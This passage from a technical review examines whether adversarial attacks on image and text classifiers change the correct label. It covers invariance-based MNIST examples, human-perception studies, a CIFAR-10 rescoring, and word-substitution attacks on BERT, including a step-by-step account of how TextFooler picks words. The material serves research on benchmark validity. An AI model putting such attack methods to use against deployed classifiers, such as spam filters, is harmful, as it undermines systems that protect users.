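The attacker can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, which changes the correct label. The first classifier changes its answer too, and the usual test counts this as an error. The second keeps its answer because x₂ is 1 or −1 and a change of 0.99 cannot reverse its sign. Adversarial training with this budget minimises errors against the original label, so it favours the second classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call x₂ an overly robust feature, meaning one that predicts the dataset's labels and withstands larger changes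 than the correct label does.

Each of the remaining features is weak, but together they help predict the label, so the most accurate classifier for the dataset uses all of them. Shifting each of them by about 1/√d is enough to change the classifier's prediction without changing x₁ much. Ordinary training can therefore make a model too sensitive, while adversarial training with too large a budget can make it too invariant.

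For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as an overly robust feature. This count probably has little to do with whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 also barely affects the count, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. Grey, half-altered digits would expose a model that relied on the count, but MNIST contains hardly any, and collecting more digits in the same way would not supply them.

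This also limits what one can conclude from the distance between classes in a dataset. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that any two MNIST training digits with different labels differ by at least 0.737 at some pixel. They proved that if all inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, some classifier gives every point within r of an input the same label as that input. They concluded that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

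For the MNIST training digits, r is about 0.37, so the theorem allows a perfect score at a budget of 0.3. Pairs as close as the minimum distance seem to be rare, since *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest distance of 0.88 in a sample of 10,000 digits. But people read some digits altered by 0.3 as different digits, and a classifier with a perfect score would get all of these wrong. The theorem rules out a conflict between the original labels, but it doesn't establish how people would label the images in between. The conclusion is safer at 0.1, which the same paper lists as the typical budget for MNIST.

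Excessive invariance can also arise without adversarial training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, which introduced invariance-based examples, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) attributed it to the standard training loss, which does not reward a model for using more evidence than it needs. They added to each MNIST digit a single pixel whose position indicated the class. A standard network made no errors on these digits but misclassified 73.8% when the pixel was removed. Their alternative loss penalises information about the class that the network retains but does not use for its answer. In another type of network, it reduced the error rate on digits without the pixel from 57% to 35%.

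### Attempts at a repair

One remedy in the artificial task is to randomise every feature that should not matter, so that x₂ no longer predicts the label and the model has to use x₁. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues approximated this by adding altered copies of the training pictures (data augmentation). They rotated and shifted each digit slightly before running the ℓ∞ attack on it, and trained on the strongest result.

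The models agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits. High scores against the original labels also became harder to reach as the budget grew. This is a good sign, because at large budgets a model can reach them only by misreading some digits. But the models trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Rotating and shifting digits disrupts only some of the features that are too robust.

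Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained models on relabelled digits. They generated 500 examples with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them. For comparison, they used another 500 that kept the labels of the starting digits. They tested the models on the hand-made digits from the earlier study and on ordinary attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

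| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attack | Hand-made digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then 500 examples with starting labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then 500 examples with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the starting labels more than halved accuracy on the hand-made digits, while training on human labels raised it by nine points. In both cases, the model lost much of its resistance to ordinary attacks because the second round of training undid part of the first. Training on both kinds together avoided most of that loss.

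Even so, none of the methods beat the ordinary network's 80% on the hand-made digits. The combined method scored 13 points higher on these digits than adversarial training alone, but 10 points lower on ordinary attacks. Rauter and colleagues calculate that it is the best of the main options if between 43% and 90% of the attacks a model faces are invariance-based. The combined method's scores also fluctuated during training. Stopping after 923 rounds would have given 87% and 76%, but choosing the stopping point from the test scores overstates how well the method works. The study shows that correct labels help, but with only 500 training examples from one algorithm, it doesn't show how much more a larger set would help.

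### Whether digits are a special case

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues conceded in 2019 that MNIST is usually a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, because its pixels are almost all black or white and its classes are well separated. The budgets used on MNIST are also far larger. A budget of 0.4 is 102 steps on the usual 255-step scale, compared with 8 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues replied that the harm could appear only on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become strongly robust. They expected the same harm on other datasets once models improved.

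Some later studies removed the budget. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues started from a photograph of a goose and moved it step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier, choosing only directions that left the model's confidence almost unchanged. The final picture clearly shows a dog, but the model still classifies it as a goose. The method also worked on adversarially trained networks. But because the final picture is almost identical to the terrier photograph, one could equally call it a slightly altered dog that the model mistakes for a goose, which is the familiar kind of adversarial example. Without a budget, the two kinds of error differ only in the starting picture.

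In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changes pictures by more than a set minimum while keeping the model's original answer. On CIFAR-10, the pictures become coloured noise, yet the model remains almost completely confident. A second network, which the attack had not targeted, recognised 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful. But most of these pictures probably have no correct label, so they probably don't meet the definition of an invariance-based example, which requires a new correct label. The evidence about people comes from a pilot with five participants.

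The comparison with digits is closer when the limit on the size of changes still applies. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) studied CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16/255, which permits some changes that make a frog look partly like a deer. Standard adversarial training still trains the model to answer "frog". When they doubled the limit used in training from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 81% to 65%, which they attribute to such contradictory labels. Larger changes are also harder to resist even when they preserve the label, so contradictory labels may explain only part of the drop.

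Their own method treats the two cases separately. For changes likely to alter the label, it trains the model to match a mixture of its predictions for the original picture and for a strongly altered one. For changes meant to preserve the label, it generates attacks that also keep the LPIPS distance small, and trains the model to keep its prediction the same. The method improved on earlier ones at both budgets. But it uses the model's own predictions in place of human labels, so it can't correct a model whose predictions miss a change that people would see.

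Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 CIFAR-10 pictures invalid at the standard budget of 8/255. For 39% of these, most of the human judges gave the same new answer as the model. Changes within the usual budget can therefore alter a photograph's label, but in these cases the model changed its answer along with people, unlike the certified digit model. Nobody checked the pictures on which the model kept the original label, so the study doesn't show how often the model missed a real change.

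## Attacks on photographs that change what people see

An attack on a photograph can nudge people slightly towards a wrong answer, but it changes the label they assign only if it makes them see a different object. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of an omelette so that a network classifies it as a cat. If 55 of 100 people say this copy looks more cat-like than another altered copy, the attack has biased their choice. But all 100 may still call both pictures omelettes, in which case both are valid examples.

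### Slight biases in people's choices

Elsayed and colleagues looked for a bias by showing 38 participants each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The attack had an ℓ∞ limit of 32/255 and targeted ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to affect a viewer it was not designed for. The researchers also gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the picture much as the eye does.

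People made more errors on the attacked pictures, but any noise might have that effect. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount and texture of the noise but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time. Most participants were less accurate with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one (22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables).

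In another control, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups, so the perturbation carried some information about that class. The bias was clear when people answered quickly but could not be detected when they answered slowly.

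Elsayed and colleagues had only informal evidence that people with unlimited time would still see the original class. They invited readers to look at the pictures and asked 13 participants by email about one picture of a spider that hurried viewers had often taken for a snake.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) provided a proper test. Its first experiment has the same three pairs, with the same number of participants in each, as the earlier study, so it is probably a new analysis of the same data and not a replication. The error rate in that experiment was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than for the flipped control. When new participants did the cat-and-dog task with no time limit, they mislabelled 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. A budget of 32/255 therefore caused some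 errors even without a time limit, but more than 86% of answers for the attacked pictures still matched the original label.

Veerabadran and colleagues used a more sensitive method to test smaller ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph side by side, again without a time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. If the perturbations had no effect on people, participants would pick the copy that the networks scored higher half the time.

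| Participants | The two copies | Picked the copy the networks favoured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 389 | One altered to look more like its own class, one to look less like it | 53–55% |
| 396 | One altered towards a new class, one with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 55–57% |
| 389 | Each altered towards a different new class | 55–57% |

Each comparison makes up for a weakness in another. When one copy is more like its own class and the other less like it, people might prefer the sharper picture. Mirroring the perturbation equalises the amount of noise, but the aligned version still looks somewhat more distorted. In the comparison with two new classes, the same pair appeared under two questions, such as "which is more cat-like?" and "which is more truck-like?", and people's choices shifted with the question, which a general preference for one of the pictures cannot explain.

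The bias is consistent but small. At a budget of 2, the average participant's preference was about a fifth of a standard deviation away from chance (Cohen's d of 0.18 to 0.20). With two new classes at that budget, people picked the favoured copy 52% of the time, while a network that the attack had not targeted picked it 85.3% of the time. When people had to name a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16. The original label still applies to such pictures, so a benchmark can keep them.

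### Photographs that people put in a new category

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, changed the category that people saw in photographs. They altered the photographs using PGD against four versions of the same network. One was ordinary, and the other three were adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

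The main comparisons used attacks with ℓ2 budgets of up to 30, because the researchers estimated that random noise of that size does not affect what people see. At a budget of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect on people's answers, while those from the network trained with a budget of 3 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time.

The 90% alone could mean that the pictures had become unreadable, since people guessing at random among nine categories would miss the original one 89% of the time. Attacks that aimed at a particular category give better evidence that the label changed. When these attacks used the same network and budget, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing, so the altered pictures must have looked like the new category.

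An ℓ2 budget of 30 is hard to picture, but we can convert it into a change per colour value. The photographs had 224 × 224 pixels with three values each, or 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value changes by the same amount, that amount is

30 / √150,528 ≈ 30 / 388 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 steps out of 255. An attack that puts the whole change into a quarter of the picture can move each value there by about 39 steps.

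This is well above what the usual ℓ∞ limits allow. In a photograph of this size, a perturbation within 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 12.2, and one within the ImageNet benchmark's 4/255 at most 6.1. The study of nine categories therefore doesn't show that the ImageNet benchmark contains many pictures whose label has changed.

The budget is still small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. Gaziv and colleagues also mixed each photograph with one from the intended category. A budget of 30 allows less than a quarter of the second photograph into the mix, and people chose the intended category no more often than they did for unaltered pictures. Changes made using the robust network altered what people saw far more efficiently.

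The attack also worked on photographs from outside the original collection. People chose the intended category 51% of the time for new pictures of the same nine categories and 55% of the time for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. They chose it 70% of the time for pure noise, although the results often looked unconvincing for some categories.

It is unclear how many pictures gained a settled new label. The 60% is an average over answers, so it could mean that everyone agreed on six pictures in ten, or that six people in ten agreed on every picture. Only the first would satisfy a rule requiring 70% agreement. Participants also could not answer "none of these". The disruption was much the same at every viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time matters less than it might seem, but nobody in the study had unlimited time.

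### Why attacks on robust models change more labels

Elsayed and colleagues let each colour value move by up to 32 steps, more than the 20-step average above, and people who had enough time to look mostly still saw the original object. The size of the change therefore can't explain the difference between the two studies, and the network used to create the attack matters more.

An ordinary network bases its answer partly on faint patterns spread over many pixels, which people hardly notice. A small change to the pixels can reverse these patterns, so the attack changes the network's answer without changing the object. Adversarial training includes pictures with such reversals, so the network learns to rely less on the faint patterns. To fool a network trained this way, an attack has to alter the features it still uses, such as outlines, fur or the shape of a head, which people also use.

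Bartoldson and colleagues describe attacks on their robust model that alter edges, textures and colours in the important parts of a picture. Some of the altered pictures showed features of birds, deer or dogs that the original photographs lacked. Veerabadran and colleagues found a milder version of this effect using networks without adversarial training. They compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches, with those from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of the picture directly. At a perturbation budget of 16, people judged the self-attention network's pictures to be more like the intended class than the convolutional network's 60% to 63% of the time. The self-attention network's perturbations also followed edges more closely.

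Adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget does not always bring a network closer to human perception. Among the networks that Gaziv and colleagues tested, the one trained with a budget of 3 produced perturbations that disrupted people's answers more efficiently than those from networks trained with budgets of 1 or 10. Even these perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as much as they shifted those of a second robust network.

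Gaziv and colleagues conclude that such networks are now accurate enough models of human vision to find these changes. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) call networks in general promising but "not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects. This dispute does not affect the evidence that labels changed, because people named the pictures themselves.

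These results differ from those on handwritten digits, where robust models kept their answer while people saw a new digit. The budgets explain much of the difference. The certified digit model had learned to ignore changes of up to 0.4, and the relabelled digits stayed within that limit. Gaziv and colleagues trained their best network with a budget of 3 but attacked it with a budget of 30, far beyond the changes it had learned to ignore.

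Another reason invalid pictures make up a larger share of errors as models improve is that better models make fewer other errors. Suppose an attack can turn 500 of 10,000 test pictures into something else within the budget. If a weak model fails on 5,000 pictures, at most a tenth of its failures are among those 500. A model that always agrees with people fails the usual test on exactly those 500, so all its recorded errors are invalid pictures.

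Attacks used to make training pictures may also change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse after the ten-step attack they used in training. People might see a dog, a horse or something in between, but the model would still learn to label it a horse. They call this finding preliminary and do not estimate how many training pictures are affected.

### Large changes that leave the label alone

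People can still recognise a photograph after a much larger change if the important features stay visible. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested people on photographs covered by semi-transparent patterns of geometric shapes. At the highest opacity, 128 out of 255, the picture and the pattern contribute about equally to each covered pixel, so a colour value can change by up to 128 steps. Six people sorted the pictures into ten classes without a time limit, with 25 pictures at each of four opacities, including zero. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every opacity.

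At the highest opacity, even the best models in the comparison misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right. These count as errors because people still gave the pictures their original labels. An ordinary ResNet-50 network already performed poorly at the lowest opacity above zero, but the same network came close to human accuracy after training on pictures with similar patterns. That improvement did not carry over to patterns in new colours.

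The human test was small and easy. If each person labelled 25 pictures per opacity, an average above 93% means at most ten errors in 150 answers. The ten classes were chosen to look very different, and the patterns were meant to confuse models. The result supports using these particular patterns, but it doesn't show that every change of this size preserves the label.

The larger part of the study compared 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures, using six groups of changes, including the geometric patterns. When the researchers separated the effects of model size and data, a model ten times as large had an attack success rate about 12.5 percentage points lower, while ten times as much training data lowered it by only half a point. None of the attacks used a model's gradients, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models would resist PGD or AutoAttack.

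### Rescoring a CIFAR-10 test

In the most direct check of a standard benchmark, Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that their best model got wrong. The judges chose from the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high.

The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the three people did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were not. Removing the invalid pictures leaves the model's 7,371 correct answers as they were and shrinks only the total:

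- with all pictures, 7,371 / 10,000 = 73.71%
- without the invalid ones, 7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%

The rule is lenient, because a picture still counts as a valid horse if one person confidently says "horse" and the other three judges say "dog". A majority rule would have removed more pictures. But some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise before the attack, since CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide.

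#### The estimated human ceiling

The same answers can be used to estimate how well people would do on the whole test. The three people averaged about 1,675 correct answers on the 2,629 pictures, or 64%. Adding the 7,371 pictures that the model got right gives about 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%, the figure reported in the paper. GPT-4 recognised only 1,160 of the 2,629, so the same calculation gives it an estimated 85.31%.

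This estimate assumes that people would correctly label every picture the model got right, which nobody tested, so the researchers describe it as an upper bound. The pictures were also designed to fool the model, and an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

The attack accounts for only about six points of the missing 10%. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions of the 2,629 pictures, and the paper reports that their accuracy was 25% lower on the altered ones. They therefore got between 85% and 89% of the unaltered pictures right, depending on whether the 25% is a proportion or a difference in percentage points. They would have misread roughly 300 to 400 pictures without any attack, compared with about 950 after it.

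Excluding the 727 invalid pictures raises the estimated human ceiling from 90.46% to 96.46% and the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. A perfect score therefore looks more attainable, but the model still trails people by about 17 points.

#### What the check could not find

The researchers screened only the model's errors, so the screening could only raise its score. The attack may also have changed the label a human would assign to some of the 7,371 pictures counted as correct, as happened with the robust digit models.

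If 5% of the 7,371 pictures, or 369, no longer fit their original label, removing them as well would give a score of 7,002 / 8,904, or 78.6%. If the invalid share were the same as among the errors, about 28%, the score would fall back to 73.71%. A fair check would require saving an altered version of every test picture, including those on which the attack failed, and having people label random samples from both the successful and the failed attacks.

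Another weakness is that the three judges were all members of the research team. Their familiarity with CIFAR-10 may have helped them recover labels that outsiders would have missed, but knowing that the pictures had been attacked may have made them quicker to doubt what they saw. The form had no "none of these" option, so a confused judge had to guess and mark low confidence. The researchers acknowledged that three judges were too few and put some of the pictures in an online quiz so that others could add their answers.

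### Current scores and invalid pictures

The public rankings still use the original labels. RobustBench ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first for CIFAR-10 at 73.71%, the score before any pictures were removed, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. The leaderboard has columns for accuracy on unaltered pictures, accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy under any known attack, but none for invalid pictures.

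MeanSparse, which modifies the same model to suppress small variations in its internal activity, ranks second. It scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowers its score to 73.10%. For such cases, Croce and colleagues supplement AutoAttack with attacks that outside researchers adapt to a particular defence.

On ImageNet, where the budget is smaller (4/255), Bunzel reports that the leading model, another MeanSparse variant, has an accuracy of 78.80% on unaltered pictures and 62.12% under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that a stronger attack might lower the AutoAttack score here too. Nobody has published a comparable human check of the ImageNet benchmark, so we don't know what share of its recorded errors come from invalid pictures.

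Benchmark organisers cannot simply delete the 727 pictures from the test, because AutoAttack alters photographs separately for each model. A photograph that became unrecognisable in an attack on one model may stay clear in an attack on another, so people would have to check the altered photographs for each model.

The correction could also change the order of the leading models. If people screened MeanSparse's 2,690 errors under the stronger attack in the same way and found 804 invalid, only 77 more than for the first-placed model, MeanSparse would match that model's 79.49%. The lead of 0.61 points on the current leaderboard is therefore too small to establish which model agrees better with people.

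## Word substitutions that change what a text says

If an attacker raises one colour value in a photograph by a single step out of 255, nobody can see the difference. But the smallest possible change to a text is one character, and that can turn "this drug is now safe" into "this drug is not safe". Limiting the number of changed letters or words therefore does little to preserve the label. Most attacks on text instead try to keep the meaning, usually by replacing words with synonyms.

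A word substitution can change a text's meaning without changing its label. A film review, for example, can lose half its detail and still be negative. The opposite can happen too, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's day.

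### How TextFooler picks its words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that later audits examined most, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs only the model's answers and confidence scores, and it works in four steps:

1. Rank the words. Delete each word in turn and record how much the model's answer depends on it. Ignore very common words such as "the".
2. Propose substitutes. Represent every word as a vector, a list of numbers, and take the 50 words whose vectors are most similar to that of the top-ranked word. Other researchers had adjusted these vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
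3. Filter them. Drop substitutes that fall below a minimum word similarity, are a different part of speech, or make the sentence too dissimilar. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns sentences into vectors for the last check.
4. Query the model. If any remaining substitute changes the answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise use the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

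The score in the first step is

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

where F is the model's confidence in the original label of text X. If deleting the word w changes the answer, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence for the new answer. Suppose a model is 84% sure that a review is negative, but only 30% sure once "hardly" is gone. Its confidence in "positive" has risen from 16% to 70%, so "hardly" scores 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. A word whose removal lowers the confidence from 84% to 80% scores 0.04.

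TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews by changing about one word in six.

One of those reviews calls a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". BERT classified it as negative with 83.9% confidence. TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT then classified the review as positive with 99.8% confidence. The swap turns a complaint into something like a compliment, even though both words are adverbs and are nearly interchangeable in some sentences ("we had hardly sat down", "we had just sat down"). "Ho-hum" still suggests a negative review, but a reader who has not seen the original could reasonably consider the altered version positive.

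In a clearer case, another review says the film-makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler changed to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and most readers would change theirs too. The usual test counts this as a success for the attack.

### Why bad substitutes pass the filters

Many words have several senses, and a synonym for one sense can be wrong for another. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "I highly recommend it". "Commend" could replace "recommend" here, but "urge" fits only the other sense of the word, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions made by PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Only 20.2%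 were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense.

TextFooler's word vectors are a worse source of synonyms. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word.

The sentence-similarity filter catches few of these substitutions. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, sentence similarity fell by about as much as when they used synonyms. Even when they used random common words, it stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and attacks often set the minimum at 0.85 or lower. Sentence similarity is therefore a poor match for human judgement, as pixel distance is.

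TextFooler's filter also has a loophole. It compares each new version of the text with the previous one instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) closed this loophole in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. With the same thresholds, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

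Still, a poor synonym may not change the label. Chiang and Lee studied news items classified by topic, and a football report remains a sports story if "urge" replaces "recommend". Researchers have to ask readers to find out whether labels changed.

### Ratings of meaning

Morris and colleagues studied two attacks, TextFooler and an earlier one based on a genetic algorithm, and took 100 successful examples of each attack on each dataset. Ten people compared each altered text with its original and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. The researchers wanted at least 4, the score for "agree".

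Later papers often misreport this study. For example, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, cite it as finding that 38% of automatic changes altered the meaning. In the original study, an automatic checker found new grammatical errors in 38% of the altered texts. The study's evidence on meaning is the average ratings, which don't show what percentage of texts changed in meaning.

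Morris and colleagues then asked people which thresholds would preserve the meaning. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 (Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7) to 0.9, set the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, measured with a different encoder, and added the grammar checker.

| Reviews | Meaning rating, original thresholds | Meaning rating, stricter | Attack success, original thresholds | Attack success, stricter |
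|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word threshold made the most difference. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on the short reviews from 10.6% back to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised the rate only to 11.6%. The attack on "hardly memorable" failed under the stricter rules.

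The stricter success rates are best read as a measure of how often this one attack succeeds when it avoids most of the doubtful words. More than a tenth of the reviews may have a valid adversarial version, because a strict threshold also removes harmless substitutions. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some swaps well below 0.9.

The choice of threshold also affects training. Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's 7,382 successful examples to BERT's training data with their original labels, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly. Adding the 825 examples from the stricter attack raised it slightly. This is consistent with some examples in the larger set being mislabeled. Neither set made BERT noticeably harder to attack, however.

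Hauser and colleagues judged attacks much more harshly, concluding that 96% to 99% of successful ones did not preserve meaning. They studied TextFooler, PWWS and two attacks that use BERT to suggest words, BERT-Attack and BAE. People saw single substitutions with a few words of context and rated from 1 to 7 whether each preserved the meaning. A substitution counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree". The valid share was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

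Nobody rated the complete texts. The researchers estimated the share of valid attacks from the single substitutions:

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · vⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of actual attacks that change i words, and v is the share of substitutions that pass. With v = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance is 5.8% for two words and 1.4% for three. Weighting these chances by p(i), we estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's examples and about 1% of BAE's would be valid.

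The formula treats substitutions as independent and counts the whole text as invalid if even one substitution is bad. Hauser and colleagues argue that assuming independence makes their estimate generous, because several odd words together harm a text more than each does alone. That is plausible for meaning, but rejecting a text over one bad word is far too strict for labels, since one wrong word in a long, angry review seldom makes it positive.

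### Labels from readers

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label texts as positive or negative. They used nine attacks to alter film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each person labelled five altered texts and five unrelated originals, without knowing which were which.

People gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts. The paper describes the other 28.14%, its headline figure, as texts that people would put in a different class. But people gave the original label to only 88.78% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks lowered agreement by 16.92 percentage points.

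That gap also isn't the share of texts whose label changed, because someone who can't make sense of a text and has only two options still picks the original label half the time. To produce the gap, the attacks would have had to make about 44% of the texts impossible to judge, or fully reverse the sentiment of about 22%, with no effect on the rest.

The average also hides large differences between attacks:

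| Attack | Original label |
|---|---|
| BAE, CLARE | 55.4% each |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |
| Untouched texts | 88.78% |

The last four attacks in the table do not differ significantly from no attack. BAE, CLARE and PSO rank lowest for validity. BAE and CLARE use a language model to propose words that fit the context, but a word can fit the context and still reverse the meaning, since "the food was bad" is as fluent as "the food was good."

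People can also change a text's label when they replace words and try to preserve its meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to fool a sentiment model by editing film reviews in this way. The participants fooled the model on 48.8% of the reviews. But when other people rated the results, only 58% of the reviews that fooled the model had kept their original sentiment, compared with 90% of those that didn't. In many of the successful cases, the model's prediction apparently changed because the sentiment had changed. TextFooler fooled the same model on almost every review, and 93% of the reviews it successfully altered kept their sentiment.

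The AdvGLUE benchmark appears to tell a different story. To build it, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran 14 kinds of attack on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and report in *Adversarial GLUE* that around 90% of the results either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Their own breakdown does not support that description. For every 100 successful word-level attacks on sentiment, the outcome was roughly:

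- 62 failed to fool all three of the models used for screening
- 16 changed too many words, usually more than 15%
- 8 lacked agreement among at least four of the five annotators
- 4 had an agreed label that differed from the original
- 10 entered the benchmark

Automatic filters therefore removed 78 of the 90 rejected texts. People read 22 texts and rejected the other 12. The four-out-of-five rule is strict even for ordinary text. Annotators were right 89.2% of the time on unaltered sentences, so if their errors were independent, about 9% of such sentences would fail the rule.

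The screening may also have raised the share of texts whose label had changed. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one, all three models are likely to change their answers, so keeping only the texts that change all three answers favours such edits.

Annotators rejected only 22% of the sentiment texts they saw from TextBugger, which misspells words, compared with 63% of those from TextFooler, which replaces words with other real ones. A reader can turn "fo01ish" back into "foolish" but cannot recover a word that has been replaced.

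### One attack, six verdicts

These studies seem to disagree about TextFooler, but they asked different questions.

| Study | What people judged | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | Sentiment of the text | Average rating on the original side | 93% |
| Jin and colleagues | Label of the text | Same label as the original text | 92% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Label of the text | Each answer matches the original label | 85.9% |
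| Wang and colleagues | Label, after screening | Four of five agree on the original label | 37% |
| Morris and colleagues | Meaning, beside the original | Average rating of at least 4 out of 5 | Average of 3.28 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Meaning of single swaps | Every swap rated at least 5 out of 7 | About 4% |

The three highest figures are close together, and all concern the label of a film or business review. The lower figures come from screening and a strict agreement rule, or from asking about meaning. TextFooler therefore usually preserves a review's sentiment but often distorts its details.

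Morris and colleagues warn against asking people whether two passages are "similar", because they tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning differs. Jin and colleagues had asked roughly that question about their attack, TextFooler, which scored 0.91 out of 1 on short film reviews.

How often the label is preserved also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues also attacked a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and there the label stayed the same in 85% of cases instead of 92%. "A kid with a red hat is running" implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so swapping "kid" for "girl" changes the correct answer. The same swap would rarely change the label of a film review.

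### Attackers who don't mind bad prose

Some attackers don't need natural sentences. A spammer wants the advertisement to get past the filter and the reader to understand the offer, and will accept clumsy grammar to achieve both. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* and argue that security research should start from what real attackers want.

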